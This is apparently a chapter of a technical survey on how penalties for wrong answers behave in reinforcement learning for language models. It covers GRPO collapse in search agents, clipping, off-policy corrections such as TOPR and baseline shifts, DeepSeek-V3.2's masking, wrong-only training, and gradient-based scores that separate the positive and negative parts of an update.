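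Better evidence for choosing the tokens carefully comes from weakening the penalty on every token of the wrong answers. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 40.0, below ordinary GRPO, whereas weakening the penalty only on selected tokens gave averages between 41.5 and 41.9 for three threshold settings. Even this difference depends partly on three AMC problems. The method adds only about 22 seconds to a training step of roughly 500 seconds.

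### How training on Search-R1 collapses

Lazy displacement slowed learning in those maths models without making training collapse. It may do much more harm in a model that uses a search engine. Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model to answer factual questions by writing search queries, reading the results and searching again if necessary. Its GRPO runs tend to improve for a while and then fail abruptly. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), first titled *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*, attributes these failures to displacement.

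They describe three phases. At first, rewards rise but the likelihood of right answers barely changes. Between about steps 60 and 120 of the run they plot, that likelihood falls slowly while rewards keep rising and the gradients stay steady. A developer who watched only the usual curves would see nothing wrong. After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply, the gradients surge and the reward falls. In single-update tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct between steps 120 and 140, right answers lost probability on more than half of the questions.

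This is worse in search than in maths because the model writes a query first, and a good query often precedes a wrong final answer. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of the wrong responses retrieved the same documents as the query in a right response. If every response in a group opens with an equally good query, the pushes on the queries cancel out, so training doesn't reinforce good searching, and differences in wording leave some queries with a net penalty. The first query's likelihood began higher than that of the model's next action, but it fell faster and was lower from about step 110.

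Retrieved text also makes the model less certain of what to write next, because the model didn't write it. Training doesn't score this text, but it stays in the context, and each further round of searching lowers the likelihood of the response. The uncertainty makes the model's prediction errors $e-p$ larger. Each penalty then interferes more with the right answers and makes them even less likely, a feedback loop that Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

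Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, and the model began to write random tokens. This does not look like the squeezing effect, which would lower entropy. It is closer to the runs in which YSS and colleagues penalised only likely tokens, and a partly trained model would assign fairly high probability to a correct search query.

To stop the decline, the researchers add a regulariser called LLDS to the GRPO loss. It covers responses whose advantage is zero or positive. For each token, let $\Delta_k$ be the drop in log-probability since the model sampled the batch. Each action, such as a query or an answer, contributes

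$$\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Bigr]\,\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

to the loss, times a weight of usually 0.2 and averaged over tokens. Suppose that the log-probabilities of a three-token query change by −0.5, +0.2 and +0.1. The query as a whole has become less likely, so the first token incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the other two had risen by 0.4 each, the whole query would have gained and there would be no penalty.

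All four models collapsed within 300 steps without the regulariser, and none collapsed with it. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, best point before collapse | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

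The smallest model without instruction training tended to search only once per question. A variant that penalises final-answer tokens less encouraged it to search more and raised its average score to 0.440.

These improvements are large, although part of them may come from being able to train for longer. They are also weaker evidence about the cause of the collapse than they seem, because LLDS opposes any update that makes good responses less likely. It might therefore prevent a collapse that had another cause, such as numerical mismatches between the software used for sampling and the software used for training, which other researchers have blamed for such failures. The amount of regularisation does matter in the expected way, though. With a weight of 0.01, the collapse came at about step 220 instead of 200.

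### What clipping limits

GRPO already has a brake of its own, which it inherits from PPO. Let $\gamma$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. The objective for that token is

$$\min\bigl(\gamma A,\ \text{clip}(\gamma,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. For a negative advantage, this simplifies to $A\max(\gamma, 1-\varepsilon)$. Its gradient is $\gamma A\,\nabla\log\pi$ when $\gamma$ is above $1-\varepsilon$, and zero when it is below. The table shows the size of the factor $\gamma A$ in the example with two right answers out of eight, for $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

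| Ratio $\gamma$ | Upward push in a right answer | Downward push in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.77 |

A penalised token gets no further push down once its probability falls below 80% of what it was at sampling. If its probability rises above 120% of that value, the push has no limit and keeps growing with the ratio of the current probability to the original. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a penalised token that has become more likely has moved the wrong way and needs correcting. But rounding errors on a rare token can also make the ratio large, which is how the gradients exploded in *How Low Can You Go*.

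The lower limit only partly prevents a token's probability from falling. It removes that token's own contribution to the update, but updates from other answers can still lower its probability. The limit also resets with each new batch, when all the ratios return to 1, so it never takes effect if a developer makes only one update per batch. A token that appears in wrong answers batch after batch can lose up to a fifth of its probability, or slightly more, each time.

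### Why stale failures are dangerous

Clipping was designed for samples that are a few updates old. Developers often want to use much older samples, because generating answers takes a lot of compute and some rewards, such as those for running code or browsing the web, take minutes or hours to arrive. Many systems therefore generate answers on one set of machines while another set trains the model.

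Old right answers cause little trouble, because pushing them up is ordinary finetuning and the push fades as the model learns them. But training keeps pushing old wrong answers down even after they become rare, as it does with text in a fixed forget set. Suppose that one wrong answer made up 10% of the samples, and that training has since cut its probability to 0.1%. Fresh sampling would produce it once in 1,000 tries, but it still makes up 10% of the stored batch, so training pushes it down about 100 times as hard as it would on-policy.

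Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method and multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by its reward, which in their experiments is +1 or −1. Their version, TOPR, treats right answers as ordinary finetuning would, but multiplies the push on each wrong answer $y$ by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\ 1\right)$$

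where $\pi$ is the current model and $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answer. In the example, the weight is $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$, which brings the push back to its on-policy level. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has a finite maximum only if this weight can fall all the way to zero. Any positive minimum leaves the objective unbounded, as in plain ascent.

TOPR's weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, while GRPO clips each token separately. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% less likely, every token is still well inside GRPO's clipping range, but the whole answer is only about 5% as likely as before, and TOPR has almost stopped pushing it down. NPO's weight in unlearning behaves similarly when its constant $\beta$ is 1.

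The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to sample 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then trained the model on them without sampling again. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed into mostly invalid output. PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had left its clipping range, though this is a harsh test for PPO, which assumes frequent resampling. DPO did better, and TOPR, which tapers the penalties for wrong answers, did best. Training only on right answers was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR, so the tapered penalties kept some of the benefit of penalising wrong answers.

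Removing the upper limit of 1 on the weight did not change accuracy in the standard set-up, where a separate cap on the size of each gradient hid the problem. When Le Roux and colleagues relaxed that cap and made 60% of the samples wrong answers, training with unlimited weights raised the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR, which keeps the limit, still improved the model.

### Moving the baseline

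A simpler way to weaken the penalties is to lower the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. In on-policy training, the choice of baseline changes only how noisy the updates are. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) show in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that when the samples come from an earlier version of the model, the baseline also changes the policy that training converges to.

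They analyse a model that has a separate logit for each complete answer. Let $V$ be the baseline and $\bar r$ the average reward of the model $\mu$ that wrote the samples. The logit of answer $y$ then changes in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V) \;-\; (\bar r - V)\,\pi(y)$$

If the baseline $V$ is below the average reward $\bar r$, the second term lowers every logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, which prevents any one answer from dominating. If the baseline is above the average, the term changes sign and raises the logits of the likeliest answers most, as in the squeezing effect. At $V = \bar r$ the term vanishes, so nothing prevents the answer with the largest first term from dominating.

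As an example, suppose that the old model gave two right answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer, C, the remaining 0.7. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.3. The formula that Arnal and colleagues derive for the end of training gives:

| Baseline $V$ | Right answer A | Right answer B | Wrong answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.438 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
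| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A baseline of 0 ignores the wrong answer and amounts to finetuning on the right ones. As the baseline rises towards the average, the model increasingly gives the more common right answer instead of the other. This does no harm on this question, since A is right. But when rewards vary more, training can settle on a mediocre answer that the old model favoured. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, training with baselines at or above the average settled on a poor answer, and 40 further rounds of sampling and training didn't change that.

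GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, so GRPO is on this boundary when its samples are stale. Arnal and colleagues tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH with plain REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1, and a sampling model refreshed only every 250 steps. Accuracy improved as the baseline approached the group average from below, but collapsed when the baseline reached it, including in all seven Llama runs at that setting. They recommend lowering the baseline by about 0.1, which made training more stable. With two of eight answers right, that changes the advantages from +1.5 and −0.5 to +1.6 and −0.4.

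The theory explains this only in part, because it predicts that the model will lose variety, but in these runs accuracy fell even on the training problems. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a language model needs variety to cope with many different problems at once, an effect that a model with separate logits for each question can't capture. The network can also remain unstable after its probabilities settle. With a baseline of 0.2, C's probability settles at zero, but its logit keeps falling at a constant rate. Le Roux and colleagues point out that the objective remains unbounded until the baseline is as low as the lowest reward, at which point the model learns nothing from its failures.

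Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\log\pi(y)$ to the objective for every sample. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret this term as a small amount of ordinary finetuning on all the older model's outputs, right or wrong, which keeps the new model close to the older one. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a lower baseline raised the average over seven maths benchmarks from 46.4 under GRPO to 48.4, with large gains on MATH500 and GSM8K, but scores fell on AMC and both years of AIME.

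Le Roux and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite of Arnal and colleagues. Models trained with TOPR were most accurate when right answers carried only 10% to 20% of the total weight. For a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that means a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. They also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 79.6% by keeping just one right solution per problem and filling the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. The two findings are compatible because TOPR stops pushing down a wrong answer once the model has stopped giving it. Arnal and colleagues' method doesn't do this, so it has to limit the penalties from the start.

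### Masking in DeepSeek-V3.2

At least one major lab has built a brake of this kind into its training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version of GRPO that leaves out some penalised answers altogether. An answer $y$ with a negative advantage drops out of the policy update if

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} > \delta$$

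that is, if its tokens have on average become much less likely since sampling. Answers with positive advantages always stay in. The report's reasoning is that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead or destabilise it.

The mask catches cases that clipping misses. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, the mask would drop an answer whose tokens have all fallen to 88% of their old probability, although each token is still inside the usual clipping range. DeepSeek takes the old probabilities directly from the software that generated the answers, so the mask responds to numerical mismatches as well as to the age of the answers. Neither the mask nor clipping helps with penalised tokens that have become more likely.

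Two other changes in the same report affect tokens whose probability training has pushed very low. DeepSeek samples answers with a rule that excludes the least likely tokens, and applies the same exclusions during training, so extremely improbable tokens don't become targets. It also corrects the KL penalty that ties the model to its reference. The usual estimate of this penalty pushes a rare token back up with a strength of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$, which is 99 for a token that has become 100 times rarer than under the reference model. For a fresh sample, the corrected version gives $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$, or about 4.6. Without the correction, a penalty meant to repair the effects of negative updates could make training unstable.

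DeepSeek claims only that masking improved stability in "certain training scenarios" that were otherwise unstable. The model's strong results can't confirm this, because they reflect many changes. But the choice to mask only penalised answers matches what Le Roux and colleagues and Arnal and colleagues found in much smaller models.

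## Reinforcement learning from wrong answers alone

GRPO's penalties on wrong answers can hold down the probability of right ones, yet models trained without the penalties ended up less accurate. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) instead dropped the rewards for right answers and kept only the penalties. Accuracy rose almost as much as under GRPO, and the model's answers stayed more varied. This is the strongest evidence that negative gradients can help, although the result seems to hold only when the model can already solve a fair share of the problems.

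### Two halves of one objective

The training used maths problems with checkable answers and gave a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Right-only training updates the model only on the right answers, and wrong-only training updates it only on the wrong ones. In both cases, the current model writes the answers.

Training only on right answers and training only on wrong answers would make identical updates with plain gradient steps and unlimited fresh samples. The first maximises $P$, the model's chance of answering a problem correctly, and the second minimises $1-P$, the chance of a wrong answer. These objectives have the same gradient. The updates differ in practice because real training draws only a few answers per problem, uses each batch for several updates, clips large changes and averages over answers of different lengths.

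It is therefore not so surprising that penalties alone can teach a model. The harder question is why right-only training does worse in practice.

### From one attempt to 256

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight answers to each. They measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the estimate for one problem is

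$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which they averaged over all the problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@64 of about 0.73. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 mostly measures whether the model can reach a right answer at all. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=256$ | AIME 2025, $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=256$ |
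|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

On MATH, wrong-only training came within a point of the best pass@1 and matched the untrained model at 256 attempts. Right-only training improved the first attempt but left the model worse than the untrained one at four or more attempts. The same pattern appeared on AMC23, where the model solved all 40 problems within 256 attempts before training and after wrong-only training, but only 37 after right-only training. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence, because the exam has 30 problems and the gain over the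 untrained model is only two problems.

Zhu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's "thinking" mode, in which it can reason at length. Training only on wrong answers raised the model's pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking switched on. GRPO did equally well, but training only on right answers failed to improve the model. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalizing wrong answers was enough to elicit it.

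Weighted-REINFORCE, in the table's last row, trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1. In the previous section's terms, rewards of +0.1 and −1 are equivalent, up to a constant factor, to rewards of +1 and −1 with a baseline of about 0.82. Arnal and colleagues found that training collapsed at much lower baselines when the samples were up to 250 steps old, so Weighted-REINFORCE probably depends on fresh samples.

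### Why the penalties did not wreck the model

Wrong-only training is on-policy, so its penalties fade as their targets become rare, unlike those of gradient ascent on a fixed forget set.

Zhu and colleagues write the push on a sampled token with probability $p$ as $p(1-p)$, which is the average push. When a wrong answer contains a very unlikely token, the single update on that token has almost full strength and can squeeze the distribution, but such updates are uncommon. Usually the update pushes down a token that the model often writes, which spreads probability over the alternatives.

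The model also remains able to write ordinary language. Many tokens in a wrong solution were almost certain in context, such as the second half of a word, and a token with a probability of 0.99 gets a downward push of only 0.01.

The lost probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely, since each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. An entropy bonus, the usual way to keep a model's output varied, instead lowers the logits of the most likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones, whether or not they make sense. In the dinner example, it would push *pasta* down and *eggs* up.

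Wrong-only training stops making updates on problems that the model has learned to solve, because when all eight answers are right, there is nothing to penalise.

### What right-only training does to variety

Zhu and colleagues tracked the model's entropy on held-out problems. It stayed close to its original level when they trained on only wrong answers and fell quickly when they trained on only right ones, with PPO and GRPO in between. They argue that entropy falls because raising the probability of one right answer lowers that of every alternative, including other right answers.

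On average, though, the other right answers would be pushed up too, and by the identity above, the two kinds of training have the same average update. The difference must come largely from chance. Suppose a model always solves a problem, using method A half the time and method B the other half. Right-only training samples one answer, say A, and pushes it up, which raises A's probability to 0.73 with a step size of 1. The next sample might push B up instead, but once one method dominates, the split changes less and less, so it tends to stay there. Wrong-only training doesn't change the split, because both methods give right answers.

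Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, confirmed the contrast in entropy and found that right-only training also shortens answers, while wrong-only training lengthens them. Wrong-only training also produced answers with the highest share of short word sequences that had never appeared earlier in training. When they varied the penalty by token, stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it, which agrees with the results of YSS and colleagues.

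*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) attributes the useful entropy in GRPO to the rewards for right answers and argues that the penalties for wrong answers remove "noisy entropy" from failed attempts. This may be compatible with the view that the penalties are a source of variety, because a single entropy figure doesn't separate variety among wrong answers, which is worth losing, from variety among right ones.

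### When the model is nearly always wrong

Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models and mathematics problems in their experiments. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with logic puzzles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 300 steps. "Both" is DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and SynLogic is a collection of synthetic puzzles.

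| Model and test | Before training | Both | Right only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Training only on wrong answers did not improve performance on the puzzles, even though it kept entropy high there too. Varied outputs evidently don't help when the model cannot produce good alternatives.

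The model's initial success rate fits the table better than Wu and colleagues' conclusion that wrong-only training works when the model is already strong at the task. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet wrong-only training helped it there slightly more than right-only training did. At a success rate of 1.5%, 1,000 samples contain about 15 right answers and 985 wrong ones. The right answers directly show what the model should do more of. The wrong ones contain the same information on average, but only in the small remainder after their gradients mostly cancel out, and with a realistic number of samples, noise can swamp it. When most answers are right, as on MATH, the wrong ones are more useful.

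Qwen may also have seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Some of Qwen's good alternatives could therefore be memorised solutions. Memorisation can't be the full explanation, because wrong-only training also raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on a set of puzzles about unfamiliar operations, where Wu and colleagues found no sign of leakage.

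Tang and colleagues got mixed results even within mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on wrong answers improved the reward, but less than training on both right and wrong answers, and only matched DAPO's pass@32. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress and it eventually produced garbled characters. When trained only on right answers, it learned to guess answers without working them out. Both methods harmed a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions.

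Zhu and colleagues also saw wrong-only performance decline in long runs, after hundreds of gradient steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not decline. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that Zhu and colleagues' fixed penalty of −1 "can easily lead to training collapse" and attributes this to groups in which every answer is wrong. GRPO skips these groups, but wrong-only training pushes down all eight answers, even though the model has no better sampled answer to learn from. As the model learns the easier problems, they stop producing updates, so problems on which every sampled answer is wrong probably make up a growing share of the training. That would explain why the method can work well at first and fail later.

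A small reward for right answers seems to be the practical solution. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best results by weighting right answers half as heavily as wrong ones, a less extreme ratio than Zhu and colleagues' one to ten. Weighted-REINFORCE also outperformed GRPO outside mathematics. After training on maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 36.2 with Weighted-REINFORCE and 33.7 with GRPO on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 13.8 and 11.6 respectively on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Both tests have checkable answers. *EAPO* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed these findings for open-ended questions, and proposes a version for them that adjusts the weight on good answers as entropy changes.

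### Which wrong answers teach most

Training treats a small mistake and a page of nonsense as equally wrong, but they may not be equally useful. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions had more influence than other wrong answers. Training on right answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely.

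In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately produce near misses by running GRPO in reverse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving the highest reward to solutions that are well formatted and convincing but reach a wrong answer. A second model scores how convincing the reasoning is. In one example, it gave a convincing wrong solution 3.34, a correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13. DPO then uses the convincing wrong solutions as rejected answers and the target model's own correct solutions as preferred answers. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

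| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

(The paper prints lower averages because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight.) Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, and the 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Plausible wrong answers did not, but their gains over reinforcement learning are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the largest differences on individual benchmarks are gains for some models and losses for others. The evidence that plausible wrong answers are safer than ordinary ones is stronger than the evidence that they improve the models much.

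This seems to conflict with the earlier cases, in which the rejected answers that most resembled right ones did the most damage. The kind of resemblance may matter. Ordinary wrong answers in this experiment mostly contained logical errors, while the plausible ones tended to apply a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument. If a solution goes wrong at an identifiable step, penalising the solution could target that step, though DPO would still push down the sound reasoning around it. Measuring the likelihood of right answers during training would show whether displacement occurred.

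The labels also have to be correct. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generated solutions to be wrong, DPO pushed down some right answers too. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0.

### A bounded penalty for stored answers

Fresh samples are expensive, so developers would like to learn from stored wrong answers without the endless push of gradient ascent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, replace the log-probability of a wrong answer with the probability itself. For an answer $y$ with reward $r$, the loss is

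$$L = \begin{cases} -r\,\log\pi(y) & \text{if } r>0\\ -r\,\pi(y) & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

The new penalty has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the answer's probability is zero. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to $\pi$ is $1/\pi$, which grows without bound as the answer becomes rare. However, the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the more useful property of the new penalty is that its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes rare. This gradient equals that of $\log\pi(y)$ multiplied by $\pi(y)$, the same factor that on-policy sampling supplies automatically.

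They sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems once, and gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.0% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks with the new loss, 25.6% with ordinary finetuning on the right answers and 31.0% with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 48.7%, 45.8% and 40.7% respectively. The advantage over DPO was smaller outside mathematics, where Llama-3.2-3B trained on general preference data scored 33.2 against 31.4. The method needs about half as much memory as DPO because it has no reference model.

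The penalty may not explain much of this. A solution of 300 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$, so the penalty as written would have practically no effect. The code may apply it to individual tokens instead. But quadrupling the penalty barely changed the result, and the runs finetuned on right answers also used a learning rate five times as high, which could account for part of the gap. A run with the penalty set to zero and the same learning rate would show how much the penalty contributes.

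The reported scores also appear to contain a copying error. Seven baseline scores are identical to a different model's average accuracies, and the largest reported advantage over finetuning on right answers, 19.1 points in pass@8, relies on those scores.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a bounded penalty only to the tokens that a gating rule identifies as flawed. The method needs no answer labels, and the paper reports consistent gains on seven maths benchmarks.

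### Forgetting for a single batch

*EEPO* (2025) uses a temporary negative update to find better answers. In GRPO, the model often samples nearly the same solution eight times, and rewarding that solution makes it even more likely next time. EEPO samples four answers, takes one gradient step on a temporary copy of the model to make those answers less likely, and samples the other four from the copy. The model in training then gets an ordinary GRPO update from all eight answers, and the next round starts with a fresh copy.

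The forgetting step uses the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues introduced, so it pushes the most likely tokens down hardest. It runs only when average entropy drops below 0.3. It pushes down right answers as well as wrong ones, which would be harmful if the change lasted.

The second four answers were more varied than the first four, and the two sets had similar average rewards. The table compares the method's average accuracy on maths benchmarks with that of GRPO, with and without a tuned entropy bonus.

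| Model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | EEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 19.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.7 | 35.9 | 38.3 |

Training took about as long as with GRPO, but most of the improvement comes from small tests. For Qwen2.5-3B, nearly three quarters of the gain over GRPO comes from about six more correct answers on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The entropy bonus did slightly better on the larger OlympiadBench.

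## Measuring the negative part of training separately

Training only on wrong answers shows what penalties do on their own. DPO, PPO and GRPO also make positive updates, so the effect of one negative update may not last through a whole run. Tracking the probabilities of answers can't show whether it does, because both kinds of update contribute to every change. Wang and colleagues devised a score that measures each part separately during an ordinary run. They found that negative updates move the model towards its final answers in some methods and away from them in others, and that in DPO the direction can change partway through.

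### Endpoint probing

The method looks back over a finished run. Wang and colleagues give the final model prompts that it did not train on and let it answer by always choosing the most probable next token. These answers are the endpoints, and they stand for wherever training was heading. The endpoint loss $L_{\text{end}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi(y_{\text{end}}\mid x')$ over the prompts $x'$ and their answers $y_{\text{end}}$. At any saved checkpoint, a small gradient step on a training loss $L$ lowers the endpoint loss by about $\eta\delta$, where

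$$\delta = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$

A positive score means the step moves the model towards its final answers, and a negative score means it moves the model away. The gradients of the positive and negative parts add up to the full gradient, so their scores add up too. Suppose a model has two parameters and the endpoint gradient is $(1, 2)$. If the gradient is $(3, 0)$ for the positive part and $(-2, 0.5)$ for the negative part, the parts score 3 and −1, and the full loss scores 2. The step moves the model towards its final answers, but the negative part slows it down.

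The score is a first-order estimate, with an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}H\eta^2\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, where $H$ bounds how fast the endpoint gradient can change. When Wang and colleagues took single steps from the checkpoints and measured the endpoint loss directly, the changes matched the scores almost perfectly for both DPO and PPO. Scores close to zero are less reliable, because a small error can reverse their sign. The runs also used AdamW, which rescales gradients, while the score uses plain gradients. If rescaling turned the negative gradient in the example into $(-1, 1)$, its score would change from −1 to +1.

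Earlier papers used similar gradient products. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) credits a training example with any fall in a test example's loss each time training uses that training example. The credits for all training examples add up to the total fall over the run. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* applied the product to unlearning, with the loss on forgotten or retained data in place of the endpoint loss. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of TOFU's authors by plain gradient ascent, the score for the retained data dropped about as steeply as the score for the forgotten data, with the worst damage between steps 20 and 40. Later scores were near zero even though the model had not recovered, because each score measures only the effect of the next step.

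### Which part leads to the final answers

The table shows the direction of each part relative to the endpoints.

| Method and models | Endpoint prompts | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | TOFU | None | Towards |
| DPO, Pythia-2.8B | Same dataset as training | Towards | No clear effect |
| DPO, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B | Another dataset | Towards, then away | Away, then towards |
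| PPO, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B | Another dataset | Towards | Away |
| GRPO, Gemma 4 E4B | Tool use | Towards | Away |

NPO ran for 70 steps on the 5% task, and its score was positive at every checkpoint, although it faded towards zero. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that penalties alone can steer a model towards a stable target. However, the score was almost certain to be positive overall, because with no positive part, only the penalties could have moved the model to wherever it ended. A model on its way to answering "always always always" would probably score above zero too. It is more informative that the score stayed positive throughout, since the model could have wandered along the way.

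For DPO, the models were trained on UltraFeedback after ordinary finetuning. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive part accounted for nearly all of the effect. The result was different on prompts from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic-HH, which cover similar kinds of help. Early in training, the positive part pushed the model towards its final answers and the negative part pushed against this. Later, the negative part pushed towards those answers and the positive part pushed against them.

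An earlier version of the paper tests some explanations. The positive gradient stayed larger than the negative one throughout, so the cause was not that the negative gradient had outgrown it. The researchers then suggest that the model eventually overfits the preferred answers, so pushing them up further no longer helps on unfamiliar prompts. As evidence, they note that the exchange disappeared on prompts from the training dataset. It also disappeared when they skipped the finetuning before DPO, and the positive part then dominated.

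Overfitting is a reasonable guess, but the score can't establish it, because training may not have ended where it should have. If the final answers to the Anthropic-HH prompts were poor, a part of training that moved away from them would be useful.

### Is the opposition in PPO exploration?

Under PPO and GRPO, the negative part worked against the positive part throughout. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, where the penalties stop the model from settling too early on whatever has earned a high reward. Sampling from the current model doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because the parts exchanged roles in both online and offline DPO. In on-policy distillation, where a teacher model guides training on the student's own samples, the negative part stayed aligned with the endpoints.

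With right-or-wrong rewards, the positive and negative parts have the same average update in the ideal case described earlier, so their scores should have the same sign. Graded rewards make this less certain, but something besides the reward may be causing the opposite signs.

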